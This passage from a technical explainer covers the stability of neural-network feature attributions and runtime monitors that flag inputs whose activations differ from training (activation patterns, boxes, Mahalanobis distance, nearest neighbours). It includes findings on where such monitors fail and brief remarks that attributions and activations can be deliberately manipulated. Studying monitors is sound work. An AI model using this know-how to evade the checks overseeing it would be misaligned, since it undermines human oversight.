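With o = 0.3, the octagon neuron activates when r exceeds 0.7. The gradient of the score with respect to redness is 0 just below that threshold and 2 just above it, and gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the full redness, about 0.7.

At r = 0.71, h1 stays off for the first 99% of the line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline, so the average gradient is about 0.02. At r = 0.69, the line is almost the same and the average gradient is 0. The averages are this close only when they are computed accurately. With 20 points along the line, the point at the input counts for 5% of it, and redness gets an attribution of 0.071, five times the exact value.

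Integrated gradients can also jump when the input changes slightly. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(r − o), where r is redness and o is outline, and the baseline is zero. At r = 0.51 and o = 0.49, the neuron outputs only 0.02, but it is active along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so redness gets 0.51 and outline gets −0.49. If r and o swap values, both get 0. The attributions add up to the output in both cases, as completeness requires, but this limits only their sum, so two large attributions of opposite sign can appear or vanish together.

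Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a standard measure in 2018, the largest ratio of attribution change to input change among nearby inputs:

L(x) = max over small δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The input changes by 0.02 between the two photographs. Gradient times input changes by 1.54, so the ratio of attribution change to input change is 77. Integrated gradients changes by 0.015, a ratio of 0.76. If the redness values were 0.701 and 0.699, the ratio for gradient times input would be about 760, and it would keep growing as the two inputs approached the threshold, while the ratio for integrated gradients would stay at 0.76.

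A worst-case measure can be too pessimistic for everyday use, since few inputs lie exactly at a threshold. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical procedure that works with any attribution method. It tests whether a feature is significantly important or unimportant when the input is noisy, and gives a confidence interval for each attribution. If a camera's reading wavers between 0.69 and 0.71, gradient times input would give redness anything from 0 to 1.42, and a report should show that range instead of one of its ends.

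Some papers use "stability" in another sense. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. This measures whether the selected features are enough to determine the predicted label, not whether the method would select the same features again.

### A benchmark on altered photographs

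In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compared image classifiers' attribution maps before and after altering each input image. They altered the images by a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. They tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), Grad-CAM and LIME on four networks and three datasets.

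They compared two maps only if the network gave both images the same top class. If the network labels a rotated dog "cat", the maps explain two different scores and should differ. But this rule doesn't account for how much the score changed. Halving the sticker in B lowers the score from 1.9 to 1.15, and the sticker's attribution should fall by half even if the label is still "stop sign". Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest adding a limit on the change in confidence, but did not test one.

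They averaged three metrics:

- Structural similarity compares the two maps in small windows, and is 1 if the maps are identical.
- Spearman rank correlation compares the order of all the attributions in the two maps. They rescaled it so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 means unrelated orders and 0 means reversed orders.
- Top-100 overlap is the number of places among the 100 highest attributions in both maps, divided by the number among the 100 highest in either.

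The three measures can disagree. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.97 on rank correlation and 0.31 on top-100 overlap, which means about 48 of the top 100 places were shared. Integrated gradients scored 0.60 and 0.06. The 0.60 is a rescaled value, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.2, and the 0.06 means about 11 places were shared.

#### Which of the numbers to use

The main text of *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives conflicting figures for how many image pairs passed the same-class rule. It reports 63.3% for ImageNet, but its ranges for the five alterations imply an average of at most about 41% for any dataset. According to the appendix, which lists rates for each network, 36% to 68% of ImageNet pairs passed after rotation and 70% to 73% after noise, but fewer than 0.1% passed after each of the other three alterations. The 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise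 alone, and the average over all five is about 25%.

Fewer than 0.1% of 40,000 images is fewer than 40 images, but according to the main text every condition kept at least 553. The low rates are also surprising because networks like these usually still recognise a photograph after a mild shift or JPEG compression. A processing fault is possible.

The other two datasets have a different problem. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the researchers kept output layers built for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For COCO, a set of everyday scenes, they attached a new 80-class output layer and did no further training on that dataset. They argue this doesn't matter because each network uses the same output layer before and after the alteration. But the maps then explain scores for labels that have little to do with the pictures, so the results provide little evidence about maps of real predictions.

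So only the rotation and noise results on ImageNet are usable. The table shows the composite score from the appendix, averaged over the four networks.

| Method | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The ranking matches the one in the main text, where Grad-CAM came first for every network and dataset, followed by integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME. The sizes of the scores are less certain, because the main text gives Grad-CAM 0.72 on ImageNet, while the appendix figures for all five alterations average 0.81.

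The rotation column also penalises correct behaviour. If the picture turns by 15°, a correct map turns with it, but the benchmark compares the maps pixel by pixel without turning one of them back. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves by about 26 pixels, which is enough to ruin the match between two detailed maps but less than the width of one Grad-CAM cell, about 32 pixels. So part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its coarseness. Noise is the fairer test because it leaves everything in place, and Grad-CAM leads there too.

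A stable map may still be wrong, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar emphasise. A method that always highlighted the middle of the picture would get a perfect stability score. The guided backpropagation maps are a real example, because they stayed the same when every layer was randomised and so do not depend on the model.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Position*, object to calling a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They compared three chest X-ray classifiers that all separated the classes almost perfectly. LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the network InceptionV3 as the most stable, with an overlap score of 0.777. Grad-CAM++, another relative, ranked DenseNet201 first and gave InceptionV3 a score 17.3% lower. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the method, because the gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients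 was about twice the largest gap between networks. The two results are compatible, because the gap between methods as different as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients can exceed the gap between networks, while the network may determine which of two closely related methods is more stable.

### A second run of the same method

Because LIME uses a random sample of altered inputs, two runs on the same input can give different attributions. B shows how much they differ when the sample is small. A linear model of three features has four unknowns, the three coefficients and a constant, so four altered inputs are enough to fit it exactly.

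| Altered inputs in the run | r | o | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, and B without r, without o, without s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| B, then r alone, o alone, nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

Both fits are exact for their samples. The second run never included the sticker without the octagon, so its fit attributed the whole 1.9 to the sticker. Fitting all eight altered inputs gives 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5, as before. A photograph with 100 regions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible altered inputs, and each run samples only a tiny fraction of them.

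This variation can be measured by rerunning the method perhaps 20 times with different random seeds on the same model and input. Two useful measures are the spread of each attribution and the flip rate for each pair of features, which is how often the pair appears in its less common order. Taking more samples per run reduces both but can require a lot of computing time. In the benchmark above, LIME took 100 to 120 hours of GPU time, compared with fewer than 30 for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM together. The benchmark also didn't include repeat runs on unaltered images, so LIME's low scores probably reflect both sensitivity to the input and sampling noise.

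Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran such a control in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, on a small neural network that classified tumours from 30 measurements. They repeated the calculation 20 times on the same network, each time drawing different training examples to stand in for absent features. With 50 such examples, 11% of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. With 200, 4% did. When they instead retrained the network 20 times, 87% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%, so sampling noise was a small part of the total instability.

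### A different method

The six methods tried on B attributed between 0.2 and 1.8 to redness. Unlike sampling noise, this difference is the same on every run. Each method measures something different, so an average of their results would not measure any of those things.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

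Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into metrics. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank. On B, gradient times input ranks the features r, s, o, and integrated gradients ranks them s, r, o. With k = 2, feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain r and s, while rank agreement is 0. Spearman's correlation over all three features is 0.5. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues found a median correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, across six methods and four tasks. The disagreement on B is therefore about typical.

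In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The tests in the previous section are a better way to choose between explanations.

Settings within one method can matter as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) finds that occlusion results change with the design of the patch, and warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. For example, in the small network with its score capped at 1, the gradient and gradient times input both give zero attribution to everything in B.

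Comparing methods is still useful for checking a specific conclusion. On B, every method except gradient times input ranks the sticker first, so the sticker's top rank hardly depends on the choice of method. However, the choice of method does affect the conclusion that redness mattered three times as much as outline.

### A retrained model

Suppose that in every training picture the redness and the outline had the same value, because real stop signs have both and other signs have neither. The training data then can't show which of the two the network should use. All three of these octagon neurons give the same output on every training picture:

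- ReLU(r + o − 1), as in the original network
- ReLU(2r − 1), which uses only redness
- ReLU(2o − 1), which uses only outline

Training again with a different random start could produce any of the three networks, all of which give input A, the perfect stop sign, a score of 2. Integrated gradients divides that score between redness and outline as (1, 1) for the first network, (2, 0) for the second and (0, 2) for the third, and each division is correct for its network.

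#### No ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about ranking features by importance. They ask for three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.

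The theorem assumes that for some pair of features, one trained model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. The redness-only and outline-only networks illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must place either redness or outline higher. If it places redness higher, it must also do so for the outline-only network, because the ranking is stable. But a ranking faithful to that network must place outline higher, which is a contradiction. Placing outline higher leads to the same contradiction with the redness-only network. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

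The proof is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on its assumption. The order of two features becomes close to random when they are both highly correlated and about equally useful. Correlation alone does not make it flip. In data on breast tumours, worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, with correlations of up to 0.86, no pair was unstable.

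#### How often it happens

Caraker and colleagues measured how common the problem is by training 20 gradient-boosted tree models (ensembles of decision trees) on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They averaged the size of each feature's SHAP attribution over up to 500 examples and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

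They call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. The survey can also overstate instability. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of flipping in more than 10% of 20 models, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has hundreds of chances for this to happen. This may explain some of the jump for larger datasets. The criterion is also lenient, since one unstable pair is enough to meet it, even if the top five features never change.

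Attributions may vary more for neural networks than for tree models. On the tumour data, 87% of pairs were unstable for small neural networks and 37% for tree models. Both figures include some variation because each seed used a different test set. With the test set fixed, the figure for trees fell to 23%.

#### One prediction and the whole dataset

The theorem and the survey concern global rankings, which average attributions over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue in a remark that explanations of single predictions must be at least as unstable on average, because averaging over inputs reduces random variation. This assumes that averaging does not change the gap between two features, which need not be true.

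In a hypothetical dataset, about 35% of the pictures are like A and 65% are like B. The octagon contributes 2 to A and 0.4 to B, and the sticker contributes 0 to A and 1.5 to B. Both contribute about 0.97 on average over the dataset, so a small change from retraining can reverse their global order. The order within each picture is still clear, with the octagon first in pictures like A and the sticker first in pictures like B.

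The attribution for a single prediction can still be very unstable when the competing features are close in importance on that input, as redness and outline are on A. In a simulation with 25 retrained models and five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants got a different main reason depending on which model produced the explanation. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) plots gradients from retrained networks for the same credit applicant, and some features' gradients change sign between networks, so the feature counts towards the prediction in one and against it in another.

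Attributions can also change with the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP attributions only where different models agree on the prediction, and still finds that the attributions differ.

#### What to do about it

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions from at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied. This gives up completeness to gain stability. On the worst pair in the tumour data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The rate fell to 0 with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was probably no second average to compare with the first.

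Averaging also describes what the training procedure tends to learn from the data, while someone inspecting B wants to know what *this* network did. If this network uses only redness, an average that credits redness and outline equally is the wrong answer. Variation from retraining therefore matters mainly for claims about the data or the world, such as "redness identifies stop signs", and for comparisons between versions of a model.

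Grouping correlated features takes less computation. On A, the group "red octagon" gets 2 from all three networks. Grouping works less well on inputs that break the correlation. On B, the group gets 0.4, 1.6 and 0, because the training pictures included no very red object that is barely octagonal, and so did not constrain how the networks treat one.

There is little evidence for language models. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, five times to classify the sentiment of sentences and ranked words by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". Attention is a poor attribution method, so this shows only that the problem also occurs outside tables of data.

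### A retrained dictionary of internal features

When the internal features come from a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder adds its own variation, even if the model it describes hasn't changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They used the same data in the same order each time and changed only the random starting weights.

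Each unit has a direction, the vector it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activations. The researchers counted a unit as reappearing in another autoencoder if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some unit there, where 1 means the same direction. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main setup, 52% of units were stable and 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

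Those shares depend on the type of autoencoder. One that penalises large activations, instead of keeping a fixed number of units active, had 81% stable units and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 89% for the main type. For the main type, the unstable share rose from 5% to 12% as the number of active units per token increased from 32 to 80.

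Unstable units mattered less to the model. Removing them damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's next-word predictions far less than removing stable units did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable units to allow for their lower frequency. Automatic descriptions of unstable units were also more likely to mention surface details, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable units. A convincing description is not evidence that a unit is stable, though. Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights still got good description scores, but their share of stable units fell sharply.

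Many of the unstable units seem to divide up the same region of activation space in different ways. Together, the directions of the unstable units in one autoencoder covered nearly the same region as those in another. In the small network, one dictionary might use h1 and h2, and another the mixed units p and q. Their individual attributions for B are very different, (0.4, 1.5) and (2.1, −0.2), but each pair adds up to 1.9. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which they knew the right units, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable unit in a real model.

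An explanation that depends on one autoencoder unit therefore needs to be checked against at least one other autoencoder trained from a different initialization. If the unit has no counterpart there, it is safer to report the combined contribution of a group of related units. The study probably understates the variation between independently trained autoencoders, which would usually differ in data and settings as well.

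### Measure the background variation first

Comparing a prediction with training examples involves measuring how far its attributions are from stored ones. That distance is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be if nothing relevant had changed. The two photographs at the start of this section provide an example of that case, and A and B provide an example of a real difference.

| Distance between attributions | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
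|---|---|---|
| The two photographs (same grounds) | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| A and B (different grounds) | 2.06 | 1.88 |

The real difference is more than 120 times the background variation with integrated gradients, but only 1.3 times with gradient × input, where a distance of 1.5 could come from a sticker or from a slightly duller photograph. A difference from training that is smaller than the background variation is not meaningful, however unusual the heat map looks.

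To estimate the background for a prediction, make about 20 copies of the input with small changes of the kind that occur in use, such as camera noise in an image or altered spacing in a prompt. Keep only the copies that produce the same output with a score close to the original. For a language model, score the same stored response each time, so that every attribution explains the same output. Then compute the attribution for each copy, using a new random seed if the method samples, and record its distance from the original attribution.

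If the new prediction's distance from a stored example came from the same distribution as 20 background distances, it would have only a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of exceeding them all. A difference larger than the background is worth examining but not suspicious on its own, since two ordinary stop signs also differ by more than camera noise.

The other sources call for different treatment:

| Source | In a comparison with training |
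|---|---|
| Method, baseline and settings | Keep them identical for the new and stored attributions |
| Dictionary of internal features | Use the same one throughout, and repeat important findings with a second |
| Model weights | Recompute the stored attributions after every retraining |

Suppose a company retrains the original network, gets the redness-only version, and skips the last step. A's attributions change from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0), a distance of 1.41, although A is a perfect stop sign and its score hasn't changed. Compared with the old reference set, every ordinary stop sign would look like an anomaly.

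The background measures accidental variation only, and people can also manipulate attributions on purpose without noticeably changing the prediction.

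## Comparing activations with those recorded in training

B's score came mostly from its sticker. To find out whether the network has labelled other signs for similar reasons, one can compare B's activations, (0.2, 1), with those from training examples. The comparison takes little compute, because the network computes its activations anyway and no attribution is needed.

The user first chooses a layer, usually one near the output, where neurons tend to respond to shapes or objects instead of edges. The user then runs the trained network on the reference set and stores that layer's activations for each example, grouped by class. Most methods keep only the examples that the network classified correctly. When a new input arrives, the network predicts a class, and a program called a monitor computes a deviation score, which is the distance between the new activations and those stored for that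 class.

Storing the training activations by class can help reveal misclassifications. If the network labels a scooter "car", the activations may still resemble those of scooters in the training set, so a comparison with the whole set could miss the error. A comparison with only the activations stored for cars is more likely to catch it.

### On/off patterns

Cheng and colleagues introduced this kind of monitor in 2018. It records one bit per neuron, 1 for activated and 0 for suppressed. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the patterns of those it classified correctly, in a separate set for each class. The monitor gives a warning if a new input's pattern is not in the set for its predicted class.

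An exact match is usually too strict a test. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, so ordinary images will often have a pattern that no training image had. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns close to a stored one. They measure closeness by Hamming distance, the number of neurons on which two patterns differ. With 40 neurons, allowing a distance of 1 adds at most 40 patterns for each stored one, and allowing a distance of 2 adds at most 780 more.

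Suppose the small network's reference set contains only clean stop signs like A, whose pattern is (1, 0). B's pattern, (1, 1), differs in one position, so the monitor flags B if the allowed distance is 0 and accepts it if the allowed distance is 1. With only two neurons, an allowed distance of 1 is far too loose because it accepts every pattern except (0, 1).

The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the neurons. Similar patterns share branches, and a lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. In practice, these diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring the neurons with the largest gradients for the class and letting the others take any value.

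They used labelled validation images to choose the allowed distance, raising it until the flagged images were often misclassified. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column below is calculated from their figures by multiplying the share of images flagged by the share of flagged images that were misclassified, then dividing by 1.19%.

| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were wrong | Share of all errors caught |
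|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

In 10,000 images, the network makes 119 errors. At distance 0, the monitor catches 82 of them and gives 684 false alarms. At distance 2, it catches 19 and gives 41 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Even at distance 0, a flagged image is about nine times as likely to be wrong as an average one, so the patterns carry information about errors.

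Some false alarms in this count may be correct detections of unusual activation patterns. The monitor checks whether a pattern has a precedent in training, and the model may have labelled some of the 41 images correctly for unusual reasons, as it may have done with B.

Cheng and colleagues also monitored the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network, using 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer. When the distance increased from 0 to 3, the share of images flagged fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a set of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 flagged images at distance 0 and 6 among 11 at distance 3. At distance 3 the monitor therefore missed only two more errors than at distance 0, but the result is based on very few images.

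A warning from this method means exactly that no stored pattern lies within the allowed distance, and the method requires no assumption about how activations are distributed. But a tiny change in the input can flip a bit and cause a false alarm. For example, the nearly identical photographs with a redness of 0.71 and 0.69 have the patterns (1, 1) and (0, 1). Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* reduces such false alarms by calculating the worst-case effect of small input changes on each neuron while building the monitor. This version can also use more than one bit per neuron, for example to record whether h2 is off, weak or strong.

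Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, extended the idea to convolutional layers. Recording every position in these layers would make the patterns far too long, so they keep only the largest activation in each neuron's map and set a bit to 1 if that value is high compared with the rest of the layer. They store every training pattern directly instead of using a decision diagram, and find the nearest one by fast bitwise comparison on a graphics processor. Several layers contribute to the decision.

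They tested whether the monitor could tell images from a familiar dataset apart from images from an unfamiliar one. Over 308 combinations of datasets, its average AUROC with the network VGG-16 was 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the next best method, the Mahalanobis distance described below. With ResNet-50 the figures were 0.857 and 0.846. The Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases, such as VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.887 to the monitor's 0.836. The monitor needs an unfamiliar dataset for tuning its settings, though Olber and colleagues always tested it on a different one.

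### Ranges of values

One bit per neuron ignores how strongly the neuron fires. Consider a more varied reference set of six pictures, all correctly labelled "stop sign".

| Reference picture | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sign (input A) | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly faded | 0.8 | 0 |
| Slightly faded, with a smudge | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clean, with a smudge | 1 | 0.1 |
| Clean, with a full sticker | 1 | 1 |
| Badly faded | 0.2 | 0 |

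The smudges barely activate the sticker neuron, but this is enough to add the pattern (1, 1) to the set. B now passes at distance 0, and would pass even without the stickered sign, although the sticker neuron is ten times as active for B as for the smudged pictures.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead store the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. These ranges form a box, and the monitor flags any input whose activations fall outside it. For the first four pictures, the box runs from 0.8 to 1 for h1 and from 0 to 0.1 for h2, and B is outside both ranges.

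With all six pictures, the box runs from 0.2 to 1 for h1 and from 0 to 1 for h2. B is on a corner of this box, so the monitor accepts it, even though no reference picture combined a faint octagon with a full sticker. One picture extended the range for h1 and another extended the range for h2, and the box includes every combination of values within those ranges. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by first dividing each class into clusters of similar activations and drawing a box around each cluster. If the four ordinary signs form one cluster and the two unusual ones each form their own, B is outside all three boxes.

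A box monitor never rejects an input used to build it, and the user can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. But the boxes aren't linked to individual training examples, so they can't show which example made an activation acceptable.

A single unusual training image can greatly widen a box. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that avoids this by giving each neuron a range that covers about 95% of its usual values. Few inputs fall inside every range. In a layer of 100 independent neurons, fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs would. The monitor therefore allows some neurons to be out of range and raises an alarm only when too few are in range.

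Their own contribution is to cluster the activations first, as in the box monitor, and calculate the ranges for each cluster. They set every monitor to accept 90% of correctly classified images, then measured the share of misclassified images it flagged. The combined monitor flagged 21.71% on CIFAR-10 and 49.93% on traffic signs, compared with 10.82% and 41.13% for the earlier version without clusters. Flagging images at random would catch about 10% of the errors at this setting, so the earlier version was hardly better than chance on CIFAR-10, and the combined one still missed nearly four errors in five. The two versions also use different layers. On the combined monitor's layer, the version without clusters caught only 5.20% of the errors on CIFAR-10, so clustering does seem to help.

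Monitoring only the quarter of neurons with the largest gradients caught 19.59% of the CIFAR-10 errors, nearly as many as monitoring all the neurons.

*Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules about neuron activations from both correct and incorrect classifications. It then labels a new prediction "correct" or "incorrect" according to which kind of rule the prediction satisfies more often, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

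### Distance from the typical activation

The mean of a class's activations is a prototype, but the plain distance to it can mislead, because some neurons vary much more than others and some vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

M(x) = min over classes c of √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)]

Here h(x) is the vector of activations, μ_c is the mean for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. The usual version, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes, fits one covariance matrix for all classes and takes the smallest distance to any class mean. To check whether training examples with the predicted label had similar activations, it makes more sense to use only the distance to that class's mean.

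For the first four reference pictures, the mean activations are (0.9, 0.05), the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.05, and the two neurons don't vary together. B is 7 standard deviations below the mean for h1 and 19 above it for h2, so its distance from the mean is √(7² + 19²) = 20.2. Each of the four pictures is at a distance of 1.4.

With all six pictures, B's distance falls to 3.8, because the two unusual pictures widen the spread and make B look much less strange. B is still farther out than any of the six, whose largest distance is 2.2. B was inside the single box, but the Mahalanobis distance also reflects that the two neurons tend to rise together in these pictures, whereas in B one is low and the other is high.

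Hashemi and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis monitor without clustering caught 24.21% of the errors on CIFAR-10, more than their clustered ranges did. Adding three clusters to the Mahalanobis monitor lowered its figure to 16.20%.

The method assumes that activations form a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud around each mean, but real activations often don't. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the method worked much better on some image models than on others, and traced the difference to large variations in the length of the activation vectors. Dividing each vector by its length improved detection consistently across 44 models. In the small network, this step would turn the badly faded sign's vector, (0.2, 0), into the clean sign's, (1, 0). That is useful if faded signs are ordinary, but it discards the information that the octagon was faint. *MahaVar* builds on this version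 and also uses how much an input's distances to the different classes vary.

### Nearest neighbours

Storing every reference vector avoids assuming how they are distributed. The monitor measures the distance from the new activations to the k-th nearest stored vector and flags the input if that distance is too large. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that no class of CIFAR-10 activations passed a normality test. On that dataset, they divided each vector by its length and used k = 50. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, their method wrongly accepted 29.15% of images from other collections, compared with 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance.

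The Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five collections in this average, but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. On photographs of places, for example, it accepted 83.50% of the unfamiliar images, while nearest neighbours accepted 47.84%. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect may prefer the method whose worst result is less bad.

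Unlike a deviation score of 3.8, nearest neighbours also give a person pictures to compare with B. Without length scaling, B's closest reference picture is the clean sign with the full sticker, at a distance of 0.8, and the next is the badly faded sign, at 1.0. Seeing them beside B, a person can tell that B shares the sticker with the first and the faint octagon with the second, and that neither has both.

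Dong and colleagues built a system that labels an image by a vote among its nearest training images, and ten neighbours worked well. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the original network, ResNet18, when they used activations from the 16th or 19th of its 20 convolutional layers. With the 15th, accuracy dropped sharply, and the ten images often came from several classes. The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. A practical test of a layer is therefore whether the vote usually matches the network's own label.

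For a cat picture, most of the ten neighbours had white fur around the mouth or chest. Dong and colleagues read such shared properties as signs of what the model relies on, but the method can't establish this, because cats share many properties and the network may have used others. A person can test whether a shared property matters, for example by changing the fur in the picture.

### Storage and cost

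The figures in the table are based on a layer of 512 neurons, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in ten classes, and four bytes per stored number.

| Method | What it stores | Size | Work for a new input | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | 512 bits per image | 3.2 MB | Bitwise comparison with the stored patterns | ReLU layers, when a warning needs an exact meaning |
| Boxes, three per class | Two bounds per neuron and box | 0.1 MB | About 1,000 comparisons per box | Devices with little memory |
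| Mahalanobis distance | One mean per class and one 512 × 512 matrix | 1.1 MB | About 262,000 multiplications per class | Large layers whose neurons vary together |
| Nearest neighbours | 512 numbers per image | 102 MB | A search through the stored vectors | Cases that a person will review |

Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search finds neighbours in milliseconds even among billions of images, so a large store of activations need not make the search slow. The Mahalanobis method needs many more reference examples than neurons, because otherwise the covariance matrix has no reliable inverse. Olber and colleagues found that it took 0.217 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 0.008 seconds for their binary patterns. Much of the 0.217 seconds probably comes from the implementation, because a few million multiplications take far less than 0.2 seconds.

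All four methods include every monitored neuron, whether or not it affects the label. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 could trigger an alarm by itself, which is one reason to compare attributions as well.

### When a strange object looks ordinary

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found, in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, that monitors detect small, hard-to-detect objects more easily when the objects look more like something in training, the opposite of what one would expect. They trained classifiers to tell harmless skin lesions from malignant ones, using photographs without ink marks, and tested whether monitors could detect photographs with ink. AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball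 players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

To test whether the classifier's task caused the difference, the researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. The monitor detected bright squares better than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained again, it detected dark squares better. Only the appearance of the hearts had changed, so this is good evidence that the task caused the difference.

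They then compared 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. On the real skin photographs, methods that use hidden activations lost 7.1 points of AUROC on average when the ink or colour chart did not resemble a lesion. Methods based mainly on the network's confidence in its output lost only 1.5 points but were not better overall. When the colours were dissimilar, 12 of the 17 activation-based methods still did better than all 13 confidence-based ones on colour charts, while the confidence-based methods mostly did better on ink.

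The probable cause is the correction for spread that makes the Mahalanobis distance useful. In the reference set above, the one stickered sign raised the standard deviation of h2 from 0.05 to 0.36, so B's h2 is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 19. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to lie along directions in which ordinary activations vary widely, and the distance gives less weight to differences in those directions.

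Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. These directions were found using colour charts, but removing them also helped on ink, a different kind of object. This approach still requires some examples of strange objects in advance. Varying the colours during training had mixed results, and the stronger version made the classifier 5.5 points less accurate.

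A monitor can therefore miss a sticker because of its colour, even if the sticker determined the label. People can also deliberately make activations look ordinary.

### Language models

A language model produces an activation vector for every token in every layer, and its next token can be any of tens of thousands. The user therefore has to decide which vectors to compare and how to group them.

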